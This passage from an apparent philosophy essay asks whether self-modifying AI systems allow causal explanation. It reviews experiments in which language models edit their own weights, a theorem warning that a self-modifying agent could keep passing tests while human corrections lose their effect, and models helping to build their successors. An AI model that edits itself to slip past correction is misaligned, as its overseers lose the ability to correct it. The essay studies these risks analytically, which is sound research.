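The formula shrinks the part of a matrix's output that lies along u by 5% and leaves the rest unchanged. If the output were (3, 4) and u pointed along the first coordinate, the edit would change it to (2.85, 4). The model had tried editing later layers first but dropped those edits when its tests went badly.

Accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3% on 490 problems that no session had used, with eight answers to each problem. The researchers had chosen this test in advance. If the edit had no effect, a rise at least this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

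The headline gain of 6.6 points comes from a second series of eight sessions, in which the software ran one extra check on reserved practice problems before the model decided whether to submit its edit. The model withdrew its edit in five sessions and submitted it in three. The best edit added 0.5 to a timing parameter in every layer of one type, after which fewer answers ran out of tokens. Picking the best of eight results can't account for the gain, though it would normally exaggerate one, because this result was so unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.00001).

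Fan and colleagues also stress that accuracy kept rising over the eight sessions. But each session restarted from the original weights, so no edit built on an earlier one. Three unrelated results would be in rising order by chance one time in six.

### A planted fault

An edit to an undamaged model may fail because the model edits badly or because there is nothing in the weights to fix. To distinguish these causes, Fan and colleagues damaged a copy of the 27-billion-parameter model by overwriting eight rows of one matrix, in layer 30 of 64, with strong random noise. The damaged copy solved none of the test problems. The researchers told the undamaged model only that some values in a copy of its weights had been corrupted.

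The model compared the largest weight in each of the copy's output matrices with the typical one. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and no higher than 162.3 in any other. The model capped the extreme values in the damaged matrix, but it had wrongly diagnosed the damage as widespread, so it did the same in 19 others. The copy then solved 33.0% of 200 new problems, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Its accuracy across six benchmarks with images also rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, although the model had not used image tasks in making the repair.

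The researchers then applied the parts of the repair separately. With only the change to the damaged matrix, the copy solved 55.0% of the problems. With only the other 19 changes, it solved one of 200. So the model had found the real cause, but its mistake about the other matrices removed much of the benefit. This was hardly self-repair, though, because a healthy model worked out the whole repair.

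None of the smaller models managed any of this. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit and described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights". The 4-billion model tried random noise and other guesses, tested its edits 17 times without getting a single answer right, and eventually withdrew them all. The 9-billion model submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

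Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale, but the evidence is thin because they analysed only one session per smaller model on its own weights. Under the same token limit as the smaller models, the 27-billion-parameter model also withdrew its edit. It succeeded in a session with a shorter limit, which gave it time for 15 tests instead of 5. The 4-billion and 9-billion models ran 17 and 18 tests under the full limit, so a lack of tests does not explain why they failed. The comparison is fairer for the planted fault, where all four sizes had the same limits and only the largest made any progress, but that also rests on one session each.

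### An agent that edits itself between tasks

*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by much the same team, tests the 27-billion-parameter model on chores in a simulated household that exists only as text. The model types commands, such as opening a drawer or picking up a knife, and has 50 steps per task and 512 tokens per reply. Before any editing, 46% of its replies used all their tokens on deliberation and contained no command, which wasted the step.

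Between stretches of work, in periods the researchers call nights, the agent could study its record, edit its weights, and compare an edited version with its current version on practice tasks. Any edit it selected to keep then went through a confirmation test on 256 reserved tasks. The rule was to keep the edit if it clearly reduced the failure and did not clearly lower the number of tasks completed.

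The agent kept one edit in four nights. It had found a direction, u, that separated its concise replies from its overlong ones. Trying to weaken this direction in an early layer seemed to make replies longer, so the agent strengthened it instead, changing one matrix in layer 16 from W to W + 10uuᵀW. This multiplies the part of the matrix's output along u by 11. If u points along the first axis, for example, an output of (3, 4) becomes (33, 4). The other 1,183 blocks of weights in the network stayed the same.

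Fan and colleagues tested the result on tasks that no night had used, with 48 random seeds for each. The share of steps without a command fell from 45.9% to 39.5%, close to the drop found in the confirmation. The share of tasks the agent completed rose from 41.6% to 45.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.9 to 5.2 points for the gain. Among pairs of runs with the same task and seed, 15.5% went from failure to success with the edit, and 11.9% went from success to failure.

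An engineer can read this edit, raise or lower the 10, or undo the edit by restoring the old matrix. Applying the inverse formula, W → W − (10/11)uuᵀW, also undoes the edit, apart from rounding, and returns the 33 in the example to 3. The engineer also has a log of why the agent tried the change and what happened, which Hillis did not have for his sorting programs.

The paper's claim of "continual" improvement is stronger than its results. The agent found no more changes worth keeping after the second night, so the lasting improvement was a single upgrade. The researchers had also improved the agent's tools after the first night, when its tests reported only whether tasks were completed. From the second night on, the tests covered more tasks when runs were short, and the agent could track wasted steps, a much more sensitive measure than task completion.

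This experiment goes deeper than the maths sessions in one respect, because from the third night on, the model making the edits had itself been edited. In Koch's terms, the agent had altered part of the mechanism that would make its next change, although the researchers still set the household tasks, the tools and the rule for keeping an edit. The agent's edits also seem reflexive, because it measured something about its own workings and acted on the result.

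### When a system changes what it can learn

All these weight edits kept the network's architecture, so they could only produce networks from a fixed set. A system might also change that set. In learning theory, a learner's hypothesis space is the set of rules it could end up with, and a theorem describes what may happen when an agent is free to enlarge that space.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) restates a theorem from a 2025 paper by Wang and others about a problem they named the utility-learning tension. It divides a self-modifying agent into five parts: its hypothesis space, how it updates, how it decides which edits to accept, its memory, and its reward. Under the theorem, the agent keeps the guarantee that it will do well on new cases after seeing enough examples, whatever their source, only if a single upper limit applies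 to the capacity of every model family its edits could lead to. Capacity is roughly how many different patterns a family can fit.

A small example shows why capacity matters. Suppose ten cards carry the numbers 1 to 10, and a hidden rule makes each one good or bad. One learner considers only rules of the form "every card above a certain number is good". Once it has seen that 5 is bad and 6 is good, it can label all ten correctly. Another learner considers all 1,024 (2¹⁰) ways of labelling the cards. After it has seen nine cards, two labellings remain, and they differ only on the tenth, so it has learned nothing about that card.

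An agent can have a reason to turn from the first learner into the second, because the second learner's larger space contains all the old rules and many more, so the agent can fit its past results at least as well, and usually better. An edit that raises its current score can therefore weaken its grounds for expecting to do well in the future. If edits can keep adding capacity without limit, no fixed number of examples will be enough for every learner the agent might become.

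The theorem concerns worst-case guarantees. Large neural networks can memorise a great deal of arbitrary data and still usually do well on new examples, so an agent that loses the guarantee may still learn well. Wang and colleagues take the theorem as a warning that an agent could keep passing its tests while corrections from people gradually lose most of their effect. They illustrate this with a small synthetic study and do not claim to have shown it in deployed systems.

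AI most resembles Kampis's chemical systems, whose possible states nobody could write down at the start, when it changes its hypothesis space. But the theorem applies to every family of models the agent could reach, and the set of reachable families depends on where the agent starts and which edits it will accept. Even a learner that keeps enlarging its hypothesis space is moving through a larger space that a theorist can define beforehand, like the universal library of proteins.

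### Models that help to build their successors

AI companies also use their current models to help build the next ones, for example by writing code. A model that writes part of its successor's training program doesn't change its own weights. We can call this self-modification only if we treat the whole company, including its staff, models and computers, as the system. By Koch's reasoning, we are then describing a company that changes itself, without having shown that any of its models does.

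How much of the work the models do doesn't determine who sets the standard. A model might write most of the code while people still choose the experiments, decide what counts as an improvement and approve the release. If the company handed those decisions to the models too, the models would begin to control the standard, and the loop would be a much better candidate for Koch's deepest kind of change.

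### Whether anything stays fixed

The table lists the systems roughly in the order this section discusses them, which differs slightly from Koch's order of depth. On his scale, a weight is a low-level rule, so editing one's own weights is a shallower change than rewriting one's own improvement code, which alters how the agent will make later changes. This is true even though editing weights sounds more radical than editing prompts and tools.

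| System | What changes | What makes the change | What stays fixed meanwhile | Who sets the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | Text and activity in the network | The trained network | Weights and architecture | The user, who judges the answer |
| Outside training and fine-tuning | Weights | The developers' training software | Loss function and training algorithm | Developers |
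| Darwin Gödel Machine | Prompts, tools and code | The agent | Language model and selection criteria | Researchers, through a benchmark |
| Hyperagents | Code for tasks and code for improvement | The same editable program | Reliance on task results | Researchers, through the tasks |
| ELITE | Prompts, tools and code | The agent | Language model and validity checks | The language model, within the researchers' checks |
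| SEAL | Weights, through data the model writes | Gradient descent | Training algorithm | Researchers, through the training |
| Models that edit their own weights | Chosen blocks of weights | Code the model writes | Architecture, tools and test rules | Researchers, through tasks and rules |
| A company building new models | Models, code and methods | Staff and models together | Whatever the company leaves alone that time | Staff, unless they hand this over |

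Every system in the table currently has some fixed rules, contrary to the premise that such systems have none. One mechanism makes each change, and another determines whether it is kept. In the experiments that took self-modification furthest, people had chosen both the tools and the tests. These systems also run on hardware that their edits don't change, as Kampis would expect.

The last row gives a defender of the premise a better argument. A company may replace its training algorithm this year, its benchmarks next year and its chips the year after. Each change relies on something that stays fixed at the time, but no single thing has to stay fixed through all of them. Koch accepts this too, since he requires stability only during a single evaluation. Kampis's argument about processors doesn't settle the case either, because a company is made of people as well as programs.

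A self-modifying system may have no permanent law at the level where we want to explain it and still follow a definite rule at every moment. With software, people can record which rule it was following. The household agent ran on its original weights until the second night, and then on a version with one altered matrix. Anyone who asks why it left a knife in a drawer can look up which version was running at the time.

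## Finding causes when the causal rules change

To explain what an agent did, we need to know not only which version was running but also what would have happened if something about the agent or its surroundings had been different. On the interventionist account of causation, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. An intervention sets one variable from outside and leaves the other causal relations as they are.

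The account owes much to the philosopher James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (2000), Woodward gives the example of a barometer. Falling air pressure lowers the reading and also brings a storm, so the reading predicts the storm. To test whether the reading causes the storm, we could choose a high or low reading at random and fix the dial there. We would expect storms to come and go as before, so the reading does not cause them.

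For an intervention on X to show whether X causes Y, Woodward requires that it be uncorrelated with Y's other causes and affect Y only through X. A drug trial breaks the first condition if doctors give the drug to the healthier patients and nothing to the others, because the first group may do better even if the drug is useless. It breaks the second if patients know they are getting the drug, since feeling hopeful may itself help them recover.

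This definition uses causal words, so it looks circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* accepts that the definition cannot reduce causation to something simpler, but denies that this makes it useless. Doctors can check that the drug trial was clean without already knowing whether the drug works, although they do need to know about other causal relations, such as whether hope speeds recovery.

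Hillis linked causes to what people can choose to change. Interventionists also link causes to changes, but not only to changes that people can make. On their view, the Moon's gravity causes the tides even though nobody can move the Moon, because Newton's theory lets us work out how the tides would differ if its pull were weaker. Pearl comes close to Hillis about the universe as a whole, where "causality disappears because interventions disappear", since nothing is left outside to intervene. That claim is controversial. Even if it is true, it doesn't support scepticism about causal explanations of AI, because there is always something outside an AI system that could intervene on it.

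### Models, modularity and invariance

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces causal modelling to the biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s. Pearl writes causal claims as equations in a structural causal model, which has one equation for each variable it is meant to explain. The equation gives the variable's value in terms of its direct causes and anything the model leaves out, such as chance. To represent an intervention, Pearl replaces the equation for the variable we set with the chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged.

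Two models can make the same predictions about everything we observe but describe different causes. Suppose Y = 2X in both models, but Z = X + 3Y in the first and Z = 7X in the second. When X is 1, both give Y = 2 and Z = 7, and they match for every other value of X too. But if someone sets Y to 0 while X is 1, Z falls to 1 in the first model, where Y causes Z, and stays at 7 in the second, where it doesn't.

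This procedure works only if we can replace one equation without changing the others, a property called modularity. A mechanic can disconnect a car's brakes without changing what the accelerator does, so a model of the car can have separate equations for the two.

The relation an equation describes must also be invariant, meaning that it still holds under at least some interventions on its own variables. If we heat a gas in a rigid container from 300 to 330 kelvin, its pressure rises by about 10%, and the same relation gives the pressure at other temperatures we might have chosen. Woodward contrasts this with the statement that all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on 8 January 1999 were dimes. Even if that was true, putting a penny in his pocket would not have turned the penny into a dime.

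Invariance comes in degrees. A relation can hold only over a limited range or for a limited time. The gas law breaks down at very high pressures, but it still explains the pressure in an ordinary container. For Woodward, a relation explains an outcome if we can use it to work out how that outcome would have differed under other conditions.

Woodward therefore rejects Hempel's view of explanation as deduction from laws. For example, if all men who take birth control pills fail to get pregnant, and Mr Jones takes them, we can deduce that he will not get pregnant. But the deduction doesn't explain why, because he would not get pregnant without the pills either. *Law and Explanation in Biology* (Woodward, 2001) argues that invariance is also the kind of stability that matters in biology.

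The argument's first premise, that causal explanation needs fixed parts and fixed laws, is therefore too strong. An explanation needs a relation that is stable enough over the range of changes we are asking about.

Some philosophers, including Nancy Cartwright, think the interventionist account gives too much weight to one mark of causation. Cartwright wants to count others too, such as the transfer of energy. These marks can conflict. On the interventionist account, a gardener who forgets to water a plant causes its death, even though no energy passes from her to the plant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Cartwright has no uncontroversial case in which the interventionist answer is worse. For software, at least, the interventionist answer seems better, because a missing safety check can cause an accident.

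### A learner unrolled in time

A learning system poses a further difficulty, because training changes the relation between its input and output. For example, a learner might multiply its input x by a weight w when the right answer is 2x, with each training step moving w halfway to 2. If w starts at 0 and x is always 1, the learner's predictions after the first four steps are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875. Doubling x after the first step would add 1 to the output, but doubling it after the second would add 1.5, so an equation with a fixed w cannot represent both effects.

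The solution is to draw a separate copy of each variable for each time step, which produces an unrolled causal graph. The weight at step 1 affects the output at step 1 and the weight at step 2, which affects the output at step 2 and the weight at step 3, and so on. The equation for each new weight is

next w = w + ½(2 − w).

Suppose we intervene on the weight at step 2, setting it to 0 instead of 1.5, and then let training continue. The table compares this with the same intervention on a frozen copy of the network, whose weight would otherwise have stayed at 1.5.

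| Step | w if left alone | w if set to 0 at step 2 | Effect on the learner | Effect on a frozen copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 1.5 | 0.375 | 1.5 |

The effect on the learner halves at every step because training repairs the damage. The effect on the frozen copy never fades.

Damaging the weight in the frozen network shows what it contributes to the present output, while damaging it in the learning network shows how well the system recovers. The effect in the learning network can almost vanish after ten steps even if the weight did contribute to the output, because the system has recovered from the damage.

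The answer also depends on how long the intervention lasts. If we hold w at 0 from step 2 onwards, training cannot repair it, and the effect grows from 1.5 to 1.75 to 1.875 as the undisturbed learner improves. A description of an experiment that "removed" part of a learning system is therefore incomplete unless it includes how long the removal lasted.

### A learner that changes how it learns

So far the learner has changed its weight by a rule that never changes. Suppose it can also change its step size s, the fraction of the remaining distance that it covers in each step. It adds 0.1 to s after any step that reduces its error, and halves s after any other step. Starting with w at 0 and s at 0.5, it runs as follows:

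| Step | w | s |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 1.88 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1.976 | 0.9 |

The rule for changing w is now different at every step. But if we treat w and s together as the state, like the rocket's velocity and mass, one rule covers the whole run. It replaces w with w + s(2 − w), then adds 0.1 to s if that move reduced the error and halves s otherwise. If the learner could also change the 0.1, we would add that number to the state too.

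With s in the graph, we can compare damage to what the system has learned with damage to how it learns. If we set w to 0 at step 2 and leave s at 0.7, the effect on w shrinks from 1.6 to 0.48 to 0.096, faster than before. If we set s to 0 instead, w stays at 1.6. The error stops falling, so the learner halves its step size, which leaves it at 0. The gap between this learner's w and the undisturbed learner's w grows from 0 to 0.28 to 0.376. Freezing a network is therefore an intervention with a lasting effect on the learner.

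The rule in an unrolled graph can change from one step to the next. If a company replaces its training algorithm in March, the variables from March onwards get different equations, and we can still ask what would have happened in April if a weight had been different in February. Unlike Newtonian explanation, which requires an unchanging law, causal explanation needs only the equation that applied at each step, so a company that eventually replaces everything could still have a causal history.

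We may also want to explain why the equations changed. *Systems with Switching Causal Relations* (2024) argues that causal models usually leave this out, and proposes "meta-causal" models of what moves a system from one set of causal relations to another. Suppose our first learner stops training for good once its error falls below 0.2, which happens at step 4. Damage at step 2 fades while training continues, but damage at step 5 is permanent. An ordinary causal model could represent this by adding a variable for whether training is on. The meta-causal model is useful mainly because it treats the switch itself as the thing to explain.

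### Graphs that include the mechanisms

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) presents a more compact way to draw systems that adapt. Besides the ordinary variables, its graphs have a variable for each mechanism, meaning the rule that connects an ordinary variable to its causes. An arrow from one mechanism to another means that changing the first rule changes the second.

They use these graphs to identify agents, which they define roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it is not an agent, because its size would not change if the pipe were wider.

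The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on its chosen side only 75% of the time and slips to the other side the rest. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left 10%. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. If it chooses left, its chance is 30%.

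The experimenter now puts the cheese on the right only 10% of the time over many trials. A mouse that learns from experience switches to going left. This gives an arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's decision rule. Changing the ice so that the mouse usually slips would also make it switch, which gives a second arrow.

Two more tests identify the mouse's goal. If the mouse were moved to a random square regardless of its choice, it would have no reason to adapt to the cheese, so its adaptation depends on its choice affecting where it ends up. If it received cheese wherever it ended up, it would stop adapting to the ice. Its position therefore matters only as a means of getting cheese. From these results, Kenton and colleagues' procedure labels the choice as a decision and getting the cheese as its goal.

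If the experimenter moves the cheese in a single trial, the mouse has no chance to learn about it and chooses as before. In that case the mouse is like the frozen network rather than the learning one. Kenton and colleagues also show how to get a mechanism graph from an unrolled graph. They start with a program that repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. Its rule for choosing in the second round depends on what happened in the first. They remove the first round's choice and reward from the graph, then merge the two copies of each mechanism. This leaves an arrow from the reward mechanism to the decision rule.

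Whether something counts as an agent can depend on how much of its history we include. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat will not adapt. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues similarly count a game-playing program together with its training as an agent, but generally not the frozen program alone. Language models complicate this, because a model with fixed weights can still adapt when a user tells it that a command now deletes files instead of saving them.

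Adaptation also seems to violate modularity. If someone moves the cheese and keeps it there, the mouse's decision rule changes too. Kenton and colleagues conclude that we cannot safely apply methods that assume independent mechanisms to data from systems containing agents, including learning programs during training. Causal models can still represent such systems if they treat the decision rule as a variable with its own equation. We can then set the rule separately and find out how much of the mouse's behaviour depends on it.

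Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the right graph if agents always respond optimally and experimenters can set every mechanism as they like. These are demanding conditions, and real learners often respond less than optimally. The labels also depend on which variables we include. Suppose a graph contains a thermometer's blueprint, the thermometer and the accuracy of its readings. The procedure labels the blueprint as the decision, but if we leave the blueprint out, it labels the thermometer as a decision instead. Kenton and colleagues accept this because somebody did decide to make that kind of thermometer.

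### Causes that run in circles

Hillis argued that causal explanation breaks down when outputs also affect inputs. Suppose two cafés set their coffee prices each morning, and each charges £1 plus half of what the other charged the day before. If coffee is free on the first day, both charge £1 on the second, then £1.50, then £1.75, and their prices approach £2.

The prices at two cafés can each cause the other without circularity, because the effects happen over time. In the unrolled graph, Monday's price at one café affects Tuesday's at the other, which affects Wednesday's at the first, so no price has to cause itself. Kampis found the same when he unfolded self-definitions in time.

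If we care only about where the prices settle, we can use a cyclic causal model with the equations A = 1 + B/2 and B = 1 + A/2, where A is the first café's price and B is the second's. The only solution is £2 for both prices. If the council fixes the first café's price at £4, we replace the first equation with A = 4, and the second gives B = 3. Fixing the second café's price at £4 would raise the first to £3, so each price causes the other by the interventionist test. If the council imposed the £4 price for one day, both prices would gradually return to £2 afterwards.

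Cyclic models need more care than models without loops, because their equations may have one solution, several or none. If each café charged £1 more than the other, no pair of prices would satisfy both equations. The cafés could still follow the rule from day to day, with prices rising by £1 every morning. If each café copied the other, any shared price would satisfy the equations, so we would need to know the starting prices to tell what they charged. In both cases, we can work out the prices from the unrolled graph but not from the cyclic one.

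Hillis is right about questions that don't specify a time. Nobody can say whether the first café is expensive because of the second, or the other way round, without naming a day. In some natural systems, the loop may also run too fast for anyone to measure its separate steps. Computer programs are easier to measure because they run in steps that engineers can record.

### Parts that cover for one another

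Compensation is harder to deal with. If a system makes up for the loss of a part, intervening on that part may have no visible effect, even though the part was producing the behavior. Suppose a run burns 300 calories but makes the runner hungry enough to eat 300 more. The run then has no overall effect on her energy balance, although it did burn calories.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how interventionists deal with such cases by separating total causes from direct ones. X is a total cause of Y if changing X has a net effect on Y across all the routes between them. It is a direct cause if changing X changes Y with all the other variables in the model held fixed. To find the direct effect of the run, we would keep the runner's meals the same.

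Geneticists face the same problem when one set of genes produces a trait and a backup set takes over if the first fails. Switching off only the first set doesn't change the trait, so those genes might seem to have no role. Geneticists therefore vary the first set while keeping the backup set switched off. If the trait appears and disappears as they do this, the first set causes it. They can test the backup set in the same way, by varying it while the first set is switched off.

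In a learning network, later training may compensate for a damaged weight, as the backup genes do. We can prevent this by setting the step size to 0 before damaging the weight. A frozen network may still have internal backups, which researchers would also have to disable.

This answers the objection in principle but may take many experiments in practice. With one backup, a few experiments are enough. But if any of 20 components might cover for any of the others, there are 2²⁰, or just over a million, combinations to switch on and off. Compensation therefore gives little reason to think that such systems have no causes, and more reason to think that their causes are hard to find.

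### Variables that nobody could name beforehand

All these methods begin with a list of variables. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure identifies how a given set of variables is connected but does not choose the set. They also require a clear way to measure and change each variable.

The theorists of living systems have a point here, because we cannot intervene on a variable that does not exist yet. A bacterium has no blood pressure, so it makes no sense to ask what would happen if we raised it. Woodward requires that the same individual could take a different value of the variable, and he doubts that we have any coherent idea of changing a raven into a trout. The same difficulty would arise constantly in Kampis's component-systems, which keep producing new components.

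Once a new variable exists, we can add it to the graph from that time onwards and draw arrows to it from its causes, although we could not have done this in advance. For example, doctors can lower a patient's blood pressure and observe the result, and biologists can trace how hearts evolved.

For a computer program, we have to distinguish the raw variables from the useful ones. The household agent, for example, edited itself using a direction that separated its concise replies from its overlong ones. Before its first night of editing, an engineer could have listed every weight in the network, including those that the agent later changed. But the list would have had billions of entries and no entry for that direction. The engineer could have drawn the full graph beforehand, but only afterwards a small graph with the variable that turned out to matter. (The relation between a small graph like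 this and the large one that it summarises is called causal abstraction.)

An explanation found afterwards still has to pass the interventionist test. Researchers could run the household agent with and without its edit. But nobody can rerun the evolution of the swim bladder without water in the ancient fish's lungs, so palaeontologists have to rely on fossils and living fish.

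## Whether emergence and unpredictability rule out causal explanation

The argument's third premise is that a learning system's behaviour emerges and nobody can derive it. This premise rests on cases like the household agent's edit, whose effect nobody could have worked out on paper before the researchers tried it. But "emerges" can mean several things, and some of these meanings pose a much bigger problem for causal explanation than others.

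### Strong and weak emergence

In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers (2002) calls a large-scale phenomenon strongly emergent if the truths about it do not follow, even in principle, from the small-scale facts. He thinks there is exactly one clear case, consciousness. On his view, a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about the brain still could not deduce what seeing red is like, so nature must have extra laws linking brain states to experiences. A language model's choice of word is not strongly emergent, because anyone with the weights and the input can compute it.

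Weak emergence is large-scale behaviour that follows from small-scale rules but can be found only by running or observing the system. Bedau's *Weak Emergence* (1997) illustrates this with the Game of Life, played on a grid of living and dead cells. At each step, a living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Bedau asks whether the R pentomino, a pattern of five living cells that grows wildly at first, will grow forever. The only known way to find out was to run it. After 1,103 steps it settles down to 116 living cells, in small patterns that stay still, blink or drift away.

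Some patterns in the game are easier to predict. The glider, also made of five cells, moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so after 4,000 steps it will be 1,000 cells away. Chalmers counts gliders as weakly emergent because we would not expect them from the rules. A glider's path would not qualify under Bedau's stricter definition, since we can calculate it without a simulation.

*Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports an objection that Bedau's definition describes only what people know, not the world. Bedau had denied this, arguing that even a vastly faster calculator would have to go through the steps. Whoever is right, the R pentomino's growth has causes. If we remove the bottom cell at the start, the other four turn into a motionless ring of six cells after two steps. The bottom cell therefore passes the interventionist test as a cause of what the full pattern goes on to do.

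### Chaos

A chaotic system magnifies small differences in its starting state. The standard example is the logistic map, a simple model of an animal population. If x is this year's population as a fraction of the most that the habitat could hold, next year's is

next x = 4x(1 − x).

The table follows two populations that start almost equal.

| Year | Starting at 0.3000 | Starting at 0.3001 |
|---|---|---|
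| 1 | 0.8400 | 0.8402 |
| 4 | 0.0225 | 0.0220 |
| 8 | 0.4476 | 0.4755 |
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0096 |
| 12 | 0.5542 | 0.1465 |
| 13 | 0.9883 | 0.5002 |
| 14 | 0.0464 | 1.0000 |

By year 14 one population has almost died out and the other has filled the habitat. Small errors roughly double each year on average, so measuring the starting population ten times more accurately adds only about three years to the forecast. Yet the map has a fixed state space (the numbers from 0 to 1), an unchanging law and a starting state, like the thrown ball. Newtonian science already covered systems whose distant future nobody can predict in practice.

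The population changes in this example can be explained even though they couldn't be predicted. An ecologist who kept yearly records could explain the crash in year 14 by the overcrowding in year 13. The starting population is also a cause of the outcome, since changing it by 0.0001 changed the result from 0.05 to 1.00. Chaotic systems are hard to predict because even tiny causes can have large effects, and no one can keep track of them all.

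Training can also be very sensitive to its starting weights. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) cites a 2021 experiment in which changing one starting weight by about 0.0000000001 could affect the result as much as redrawing all the weights at random. Unlike meteorologists, developers can record the exact starting state, but small rounding differences between runs may still prevent an exact repeat.

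### Computational irreducibility

A system can also be hard to predict when we know its starting state exactly. The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no calculation can reach its outcome with much less work than the process itself takes. His favourite example, rule 30, generates rows of black and white cells. To colour a cell in the next row, we check whether its left neighbour is black, and whether the cell itself or its right neighbour is black. If exactly one of these is true, the new cell is black. Writing 1 for black and 0 for white, a single black cell leads to

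1, then 111, then 11001, then 1101111.

The middle cell's colours run 1, 1, 0, 1 and continue without any obvious pattern. Wolfram conjectures that there is no real shortcut for computing the millionth colour.

Rule 30 starts from one black cell, so there is no measurement error to magnify. The logistic map, by contrast, shows that a chaotic process can still have a shortcut. The formula sin²(2ⁿ arcsin √x₀) gives the value for year n from the starting value x₀, without calculating the years in between, but it is useless for distant years unless we know x₀ with extreme precision.

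If a neural network is computationally irreducible, nobody can predict its answers without doing about as much computation as the network does. This is less of an obstacle to finding causes than it seems, because researchers can run the network as often as they like and change one thing each time.

### Ball's emergent orders

Dean Ball argues in an essay for Hyperdimensional that neural networks may never be perfectly explainable. He builds on the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea of an emergent order. Hayek applied it to free markets, and Ball extends it to crystals, evolution and brains. Such orders come from a long, unplanned search for whatever works. Ball describes them as computationally irreducible and expects most of them to resist rational explanation.

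When Ball wrote, researchers had just found tens of millions of features, or patterns of activity that stand for something, in large language models. He was impressed, but thought these were a small fraction of what the networks contained. He quotes Chris Olah's suggestion that the rarest features may be "dark matter" that researchers can never observe. Ball still expects engineers to make networks fairly, perhaps very, predictable.

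Ball had called emergent orders self-adaptive. A reader objected that this is true of training but not clearly true of the trained network, which is a fixed function. Ball agreed that training is the part that adapts, but replied that a trained network is still an emergent order, though a frozen one, and may be too large and complex for people ever to explain fully. He compared it to genes that do many unrelated things, none of them easy to state.

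This reply seems reasonable, but it rests on size and complexity instead of self-adaptation. It also leaves out how much it helps to freeze a network, which lets researchers rerun it with one component removed, as nobody can do with a bank in a financial crisis. Even in a market, where nobody sets the general price of bread, economists can explain why it rose after a bad harvest. A part of a system still has effects even if there is no designer to ask what it was for.

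Ball's conclusion is also weaker than the third premise. Biology has few perfect explanations either, but doctors still know why a blocked artery causes a heart attack.

### Wolfram's argument from small models

Ball quotes Wolfram's essay *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, which gives Ball's view a more definite basis. Wolfram built systems called rule arrays, which are much simpler than neural networks. Each row of black and white cells determines the next, as in rule 30, but each position in the grid can use either of two rules. The choice of rule at each position acts like a weight in a neural network.

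In one experiment, Wolfram wanted a single black cell to grow into a pattern that lasted exactly 50 steps. He trained the array by switching the rule at one random position at a time, keeping the switch unless it took the pattern further from the target. The method easily found arrays that worked. They differed from one random run to the next, and most had no visible plan. A person can solve the problem neatly by putting one copy of the second rule in the right place, but the random search normally misses this solution.

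He found the same when he built arrays to compute logical functions. The arrays he designed by standard engineering methods were easy to follow but larger than those the search found, which looked random. He notes sorting networks show the same contrast, which fits Hillis's experience with his evolved programs.

Wolfram concludes that training finds some complicated computation that happens to give the right results, rather than building a mechanism step by step. He compares this to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around. The wall has its pattern because those were the stones available. He infers that making a network understandable would limit its power, because people can't follow most of the useful computations. If he is right, we could trace a network's steps but generally couldn't give a "global human-level explanation" of how it works.

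He allows that irreducible systems always contain "pockets" where simpler laws hold, as the gas laws hold for vast numbers of colliding molecules. Training curves often look smooth in the same way, but he is unsure whether such regularities would explain how a network processes information.

The evidence for all this is mostly visual. Wolfram shows that his arrays look complicated and says we can expect the processes in them to be irreducible, but he does not prove it. Findings about small arrays also may not apply to language models. In getting from Dallas to Austin, Anthropic's model first identified Texas, so its computation included at least one step that a person can follow.

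Wolfram also found causes in his own arrays. To speed up training, he made "change maps" by switching the rule at each position in turn and recording whether the pattern then lasted longer, shorter or the same time. Each switch is an intervention, so the map shows which positions matter. He points out that it misses the effects of switching several positions at once, so it can overlook parts that cover for one another. Still, anyone can list causes in the arrays, even without being able to say much about the overall pattern. The list is long because the arrays have no plan that would shorten it.

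### Whether language models have emergent abilities

Havlík argues that emergence and unpredictability do rule out causal explanation. Each neuron performs a simple sum, but the ability to recognise cats belongs to the whole network, and no analysis of single neurons would reveal it. Drawing on Bedau, he suggests that we can find out what a network will be able to do only by training it. He doubts that a mechanistic explanation describing each neuron's activity could ever let us deduce how the network generalises.

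In *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems?*, Kim (2024) accepts only weak emergence. A network can make predictions that no single neuron could, just as a house gives shelter that no single brick could. But each layer's output determines the next layer's input, so every prediction is part of a chain of cause and effect. Kim takes "black box" to mean only that people have limited insight into how a network's numbers translate into meaning.

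Havlík agrees with Kim that emergent abilities have causes, and that a trained network with fixed weights gives the same output for the same input, apart from randomness that developers add and small hardware errors. They disagree about what counts as an explanation, and both seem to go too far. Kim treats the network's behaviour as fully explained because its numbers and rules fully determine it, but the stored arithmetic behind the faulty financial summary determined the wrong line without explaining it. Havlík is right that single neurons don't reveal the ability, but a mechanism consists of parts working together, so a mechanistic explanation doesn't have to start from single neurons.

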